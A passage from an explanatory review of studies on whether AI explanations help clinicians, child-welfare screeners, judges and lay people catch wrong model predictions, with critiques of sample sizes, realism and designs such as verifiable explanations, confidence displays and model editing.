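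*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit. The model listed the features of a skin lesion that suggested melanoma, in terms dermatologists use, and marked their locations. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with the model's prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well.

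The difference was significant but amounted to less than half a lesion per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They also saw the same lesions twice, always with explanations the second time, so the extra look may have helped. The researchers think this is unlikely because doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but people can benefit from practice without remembering a particular image.

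It is also unclear how much of the gain came from catching errors. In the readings with eye-tracking data, the dermatologists disagreed with the model 109 times out of 753 when they saw only its prediction, and 95 times when they also saw the explanation. With the explanation, they agreed slightly more often with a model that was right about 86.5% of the time on test images, which would raise their accuracy by itself.

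The kind of explanation may matter too. An earlier study by the same group found no significant gain when it showed every feature the model had detected, including doubtful ones. This time the dermatologists saw only the feature the model was most confident about. A dermatologist can also check whether the named feature is there, which fits Fok and Weld's proposal about verification.

### Child protection and the courts

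Child-protection screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they see a score that estimates the risk to the child. A software fault once miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores they saw were wrong. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the screeners' decisions with the displayed scores and the correct ones. They found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

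This is some of the best evidence that professionals can catch a model's errors, because it comes from real decisions about families. But the screeners had no explanation of the score. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view of the risk. A radiologist reading a mammogram usually has much less to compare with the model's suggestion. The study was also not a randomised experiment, and although the screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, they may not have caught most of them.

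*Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) describes Sibyl, a visual tool that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed with a child-welfare department in Colorado to give screeners something better than a bare number. The department was introducing a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that a child would be removed from home within two years. The score used more than 100 factors, and teams of screeners had about ten minutes for each case.

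Sibyl's main display has a coloured bar for each factor, such as the parents' ages, showing how much that factor raises or lowers the score. More than 90% of the screeners found this display useful, and it generally increased their trust in the predictions. They disliked another display that compared the family with earlier cases, because they worried about judging a child by what had happened to other children.

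A correct bar can still confuse people. Suppose each past report of abuse adds 0.2 to a risk score, and the average family in the database has five reports. A family with three then gets a bar of

0.2 × (3 − 5) = −0.4.

The bar only means that three reports of abuse is fewer than average, but it seems to mean that three reports make a child safer. A screener might reasonably reject the whole prediction because of it, even if the prediction is right. Sibyl's designers knew about this risk. When Zewe wrote, they had not yet studied whether the tool changed decisions, so the 90% figure concerns what screeners thought of the tool.

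There is even less evidence from courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge a pretrial risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a published formula and a few facts such as age and past convictions. In an early analysis, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This suggests that giving a judge a readable score may change very little. But the trial compared having the score with not having it, so it can't show whether a readable score works better than a secret one.

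In experiments on lending, lay people usually play the part of a loan officer. Real loan officers know more about borrowers, but they also have targets to meet and a queue of applicants. These differences could easily change how closely they consider an explanation.

### Sample sizes, realism and patients

Many of the nonsignificant results come from studies that were too small to settle the question. Suppose clinicians override 40% of a model's wrong predictions, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 50%. By a standard formula, the number of wrong predictions that each group must judge is about

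7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384.

The geneticists who saw heatmaps judged at most 78 predictions. The heatmap group in the Michigan experiment judged up to 678 biased predictions, which is one reason to give its result more weight. The formula also assumes that judgements are independent. One doctor's judgements tend to resemble each other, so the number of judgements needed is higher than the formula gives.

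If a model is wrong about 5% of patients, getting 384 wrong predictions takes nearly 7,700 cases per group. Researchers avoid this by adding errors. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, as were a third in the genetics study and 43% of the predictions the radiographers saw. This keeps the studies small but makes them less realistic. Participants who see many errors may become suspicious, while a doctor who has seen a model be right 50 times in a row may stop checking. Overreliance could therefore be worse in a real hospital than in these experiments. It could also be milder, since doctors there can examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another test.

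The results may also change with longer use. Each Michigan participant saw three biased predictions. Someone who used the same model for a year might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in almost everyone over 80, or might stop looking at the heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to tell.

They also found that only four of the 51 studies took place in something like normal clinical work, and none measured what happened to patients afterwards. In 21 of the studies, researchers only asked clinicians for their opinions or had a few experts look over the explanations.

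Such measurements are possible. In a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that screening had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If a trial used AI for every woman and added explanations for half of them, the effect would probably be smaller, so the trial might need even more women.

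## Which designs and interactions help people catch more errors?

A radiologist who doubts a prediction usually has to diagnose the patient from scratch. An explanation could save her this work, but only if checking it takes less effort than making the diagnosis. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that most explanations have failed in experiments because they don't make checking easier.

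### When checking is worth the effort

In the maze experiments, a simulated AI picked one of four possible exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall. They could check the answer by following the line, which is much quicker than searching a large maze. A radiologist can't check an answer this way with a heatmap, because it shows her where to look but she still has to decide whether the cloudy patch is pneumonia.

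A simple calculation shows when checking pays. Let *e* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, *s* the effort of doing the task alone and *c* the effort of checking the explanation. Assume that checking reveals every error, and that the person then does the task alone and gets it right. The expected costs are

following the advice: *e* × *L*

checking it: *c* + *e* × *s*

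ignoring it: *s*.

Suppose a diagnosis takes ten minutes, checking advice takes one, and the advice is wrong 20% of the time. Checking the advice, and making the diagnosis from scratch when it is wrong, takes 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes on average, compared with ten for ignoring the advice. If checking a heatmap takes as long as making the diagnosis, the average is 12 minutes, which is longer than ignoring the advice.

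Even a one-minute check is worth doing only if the radiologist considers a wrong answer worse than 15 minutes of work. If the advice is wrong 2% of the time, that threshold rises to an hour. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate model. The patient also bears most of the harm from a wrong answer, so a busy doctor may check less often than the patient would want.

The maze results mostly fit this account. In the first experiment, with 340 people, drawn routes reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares but made no clear difference in smaller ones. Routes written out in words ("left, up, right") were no better than the answer alone, presumably because tracing them took too long. In a version where the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Each saw only three wrong answers, though, so the true rate of accepting them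 could still be about 6%.

Another experiment paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. The higher payment reduced overreliance. Drawn routes again helped in large mazes, but this replication came from the same researchers using the same task. The task was also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, looked for the same pattern in 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of the comparisons, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better when they saw just the prediction and its confidence score.

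Fok and Weld found this striking pattern by sorting the explanations after the results were known. They classed written reasons for LSAT questions as explanations that don't allow verification, yet Cohen and colleagues' students did best with such reasons. A stricter test would be to measure how long people take to check each kind of explanation, and then predict which kinds will help.

If explanations help by letting people verify the AI's answer, an explanation can be useful in a single case without being faithful to the model's reasoning. For example, a separate program could draw a route to whichever exit the AI had chosen, and a participant could check whether it crosses any walls. Faithfulness matters more to someone looking for faults in the model.

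People who spot an error also need the skill to correct it. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis, for example, must still find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies 10% of images correctly, and users who can always tell when it is right. A user who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy with the AI, while one who is right 50% of the time alone would reach only 55%.

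A drawn route is less useful when the question is which of three exits is nearest, because a legal route may not be the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the best route to each exit. Diagnosis is often more like this second task, since a doctor has to choose between diseases that could each explain some of what she sees.

### Evidence for opposing diagnoses

Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested a design that presents evidence for both sides, as lawyers do before a judge. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult spinal X-rays. They recorded a diagnosis for each image, then saw two heatmaps, one supporting "fracture" and the other "no fracture", and could change their diagnosis. The system did not recommend either diagnosis.

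Experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate on complex cases (*p* = 0.045), but less experienced ones did not improve significantly. Fregosi, who worked on the study, suggests in *How to Explain in XAI?* (2025) that interpreting two explanations may have been too demanding for this less experienced group. Fregosi also reports that overall accuracy was no worse than without help and 57% of participants found the heatmaps useful.

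This experiment compared the design only with unaided diagnosis, and the clinicians received no recommendation that they could have followed blindly. Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless count it among the few studies in which explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions, and write that the design worked better than the usual single prediction.

Fregosi has planned the missing comparison, with at least 50 clinicians and medical students, and expects the ordinary recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses. Each participant would see five ordinary recommendations, one of them wrong. That makes about 50 wrong recommendations, far too few to detect a ten-percentage-point change in how often people override them.

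Whether this design helps also depends on what the two explanations contain. Heatmaps for opposite answers can look almost the same, like those for the husky and the flute, so a clinician has little to compare. Fregosi describes the justifications as persuasive but not necessarily factual. If the justifications for a right and a wrong diagnosis are equally persuasive, a doctor could easily abandon a correct answer.

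### Similar cases instead of a verdict

The same research group also tried showing past cases instead of the verdict. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedists diagnosed 18 spine X-rays. After each diagnosis, they saw the two most similar past cases with the same diagnosis and the most similar case with the opposite diagnosis. The researchers call this "frictional" AI because it deliberately makes the decision a little harder.

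| Before seeing the cases | After seeing them | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not significant (*p* = 0.53), although Ud Din and colleagues wrongly call it significant. The researchers' test treats the two sets of diagnoses as if they came from different people. A test of only the 16 changed diagnoses gives a *p* of about 0.21, so the rise could still easily be chance.

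If the effect is real, it prevents about one error in 48 diagnoses. The orthopaedists may have corrected some errors simply because they looked at the X-ray again, and the study had no group that took a second look without the cases. Six of the ten specialists improved. None of the six residents did, although they rated the cases as more useful, so a hospital that chose tools based on residents' ratings would have been misled.

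A similar case is easier to check than a heatmap in one respect, because the past patient's diagnosis is known. But as with prototypes, the program may count two X-rays as similar for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

### Counterfactual images

Counterfactual images also let people compare an image with an edited copy. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) developed a way to make realistic ones for medical images. They randomly assigned 118 people without medical training to see counterfactual images, LIME's highlighted patches or another kind of heatmap. According to Ud Din and colleagues, people who saw the counterfactual images understood the classifier better, trusted it more and were more satisfied with the explanations.

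This was one of the most carefully designed studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, with a sample size calculated in advance. But they don't list it among the studies that tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong predictions. All three groups also saw some kind of explanation, so the results can't show whether counterfactual images are better than a prediction alone.

The improvement in understanding is encouraging for someone looking for shortcuts in a classifier, but the increase in trust is less clearly good because it may extend to wrong predictions. Unlike these participants, a radiologist might also notice an edit that made no anatomical sense.

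### Deciding before the advice appears

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but changes when people see it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make decisions about the nutritional content of meals and tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

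These procedures reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people follow correct advice less often. Catching more errors therefore did not clearly make people more accurate overall. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more, which is a problem for a hospital that needs a safeguard that works for all its staff.

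An independent first answer doesn't prevent people from giving in afterwards. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for people with diabetes. They answered alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with one of six kinds of extra support. The AI was right about 77.5% of the questions:

| | Right before AI's answer | Right after AI's answer |
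|---|---|---|
| AI right | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| AI wrong | 41.8% | 26.3% |
| All questions | 64.6% | 67.5% |

When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers. The geneticists who judged photographs of children's faces did much the same.

People who are confident in their first answer have some protection against switching to a wrong prediction. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting prediction by about 42%. This applied whether the prediction was right or wrong, so a confident person who is mistaken will also be harder to correct.

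Decision-first procedures seem most useful when they make people look at something they would otherwise miss, as they probably did in the apartment-price experiments. A radiologist already looks at the X-ray, so she may gain less from them.

### Showing how sure the model is

In Chen, Luo and Sra's experiment, people became significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's confidence next to their own. They did not improve significantly when the AI asked them to reflect on its answer or when they gave feedback on it. The paper contradicts itself about whether written or visual explanations helped, so their effect is unclear. Only 18 participants received each kind of support.

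A confidence score is quick to read, but it helps people catch errors only if it is lower when the model is wrong. Fregosi describes an experiment in which well-calibrated scores made decisions more accurate, while misleading scores led people to follow bad advice or reject good advice. Showing the model's confidence could therefore work well with worst-case estimation, though none of these experiments tested the two together.

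Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy on the visual puzzles would have changed under a rule that used the model's answer when the model's top probability was well above its second-highest, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The share of correct predictions followed would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%, but the share of wrong predictions corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

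Students had been rejecting many correct predictions, and the rule removed most of the resulting loss. The researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so the rule may do less well with new students. The rule also lets more of the model's confident mistakes through, so a hospital that cares most about a few dangerous errors might prefer the students' behaviour.

### Changing inputs and asking questions

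Most of these displays are fixed, but an interactive one lets the user run small tests. A loan officer could raise an applicant's income and see whether the prediction changes, or a radiologist could cover the word "portable". With Stanescu and colleagues' headset, the user can move a physical object or hide part of it, and the heatmap updates about four times a second. Participants with a background in AI clearly preferred the headset to traditional tools, but using it took more mental effort.

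*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) reports a study of 24 people who tried three ways of interacting with three kinds of image explanation. Interaction gave them more control and quicker access to relevant information, but some controls were overwhelming. The paper recommends a good default view and a limited range of options. These findings cover how people used and experienced the controls, so they don't show whether interaction helped people catch more wrong predictions.

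Larger experiments have found drawbacks to interactive explanations. In 2019, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations of a university admissions algorithm improved people's understanding but took more time. Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan reported in 2021 that letting people change inputs and watch the predictions made the AI seem more useful, but did little to improve their decisions and may have reinforced their biases. For example, a loan officer who distrusts an applicant could keep changing inputs until one result seems to confirm her suspicion.

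Changing an input also shows only how the model behaves. If a higher income turns a rejection into an approval, the officer learns that the model uses income, but not whether this applicant will repay. The test is more useful when the output changes with a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of a form, because she then has a reason to distrust the model.

Asking a model questions can help people check its answer more directly. In two of the five successful comparisons in Fok and Weld's table, people could interact with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. A user can ask for the sentence that supports a claim, then read it. This works less well if the user has no source besides the model to check the claim against.

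Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which seven radiologists used interactive explanations that described prostate scans in terms of medical concepts. The results were positive for understanding, trust and accuracy in scoring the scans. In another study, ten radiologists gave heatmaps poor ratings for the same task. Because the two studies had different participants and designs, we can't tell from comparing them whether the medical concepts or the interaction made the difference.

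Explaining an AI's advice sometimes helps people correct their own mistakes, even when the advice is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 online workers whether passages from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. People were more likely to correct a mistaken first impression when the AI's prediction came with an explanation, whether or not the prediction was right. Genc and colleagues had expected that a weak explanation for a wrong answer might make people who agreed with the answer doubt their own reasons.

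Participants could check the explanation against the passage, which again fits the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check. However, the explanations had a larger effect when the AI was more confident. That is a drawback if it also holds when the AI is confident but wrong, because those errors do the most harm.

### Correcting the model

Correcting a model, rather than overriding a single prediction, can help every later patient with the same problem instead of just one. Todd Kulesza and colleagues called one way of doing this explanatory debugging. In their 2015 experiment, people trained a program to sort messages by whether they were about hockey or baseball. The program showed which words had led to each prediction, and users could change how much a word counted.

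Users of this program understood it 52% better than users of an ordinary version, who could correct it only by labelling messages. They also corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The researchers measured how well the resulting classifiers worked, which is stronger evidence than a rise in satisfaction. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that lay people could improve a text classifier by removing misleading words. The two experiments used different methods, but both support the idea that people can correct a text classifier when they can see which words it uses.

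These conditions were easy, however, because most people know that "goalie" suggests hockey, and each word had its own adjustable weight. A radiologist who sees that a neural network relies on the edge of an X-ray cannot correct this by adjusting a single weight.

Additive models are easier to repair. GAM Changer, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2022, lets a user drag part of a feature's curve up or down, flatten it, or force it to keep rising. The screen shows which patients each edit affects and how the edit changes the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues worked with doctors on models for pneumonia and sepsis, and seven data scientists who tried the tool found it easy to use. These findings don't show that the tool leads to fewer wrong decisions about patients.

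An edit can also do a lot of damage. Suppose a pneumonia model gives an asthma patient a 5% risk of death. If a doctor raises the model's asthma term by 1.5 on the log-odds scale, the predicted risk becomes 19%. If the doctor lowers the term by 1.5 instead, the predicted risk becomes 1.2%, and the hospital might send home every similar patient until someone notices.

Testing the edited model on old records catches some bad edits but can also make good ones look bad. The misleading asthma term fits those records, so correcting it would lower the accuracy shown on the screen even though the model becomes safer. A second doctor can review the reason for the change, but testing it directly would require knowing how asthma patients fare without the extra care they usually get, and no hospital should withhold that care for a test.
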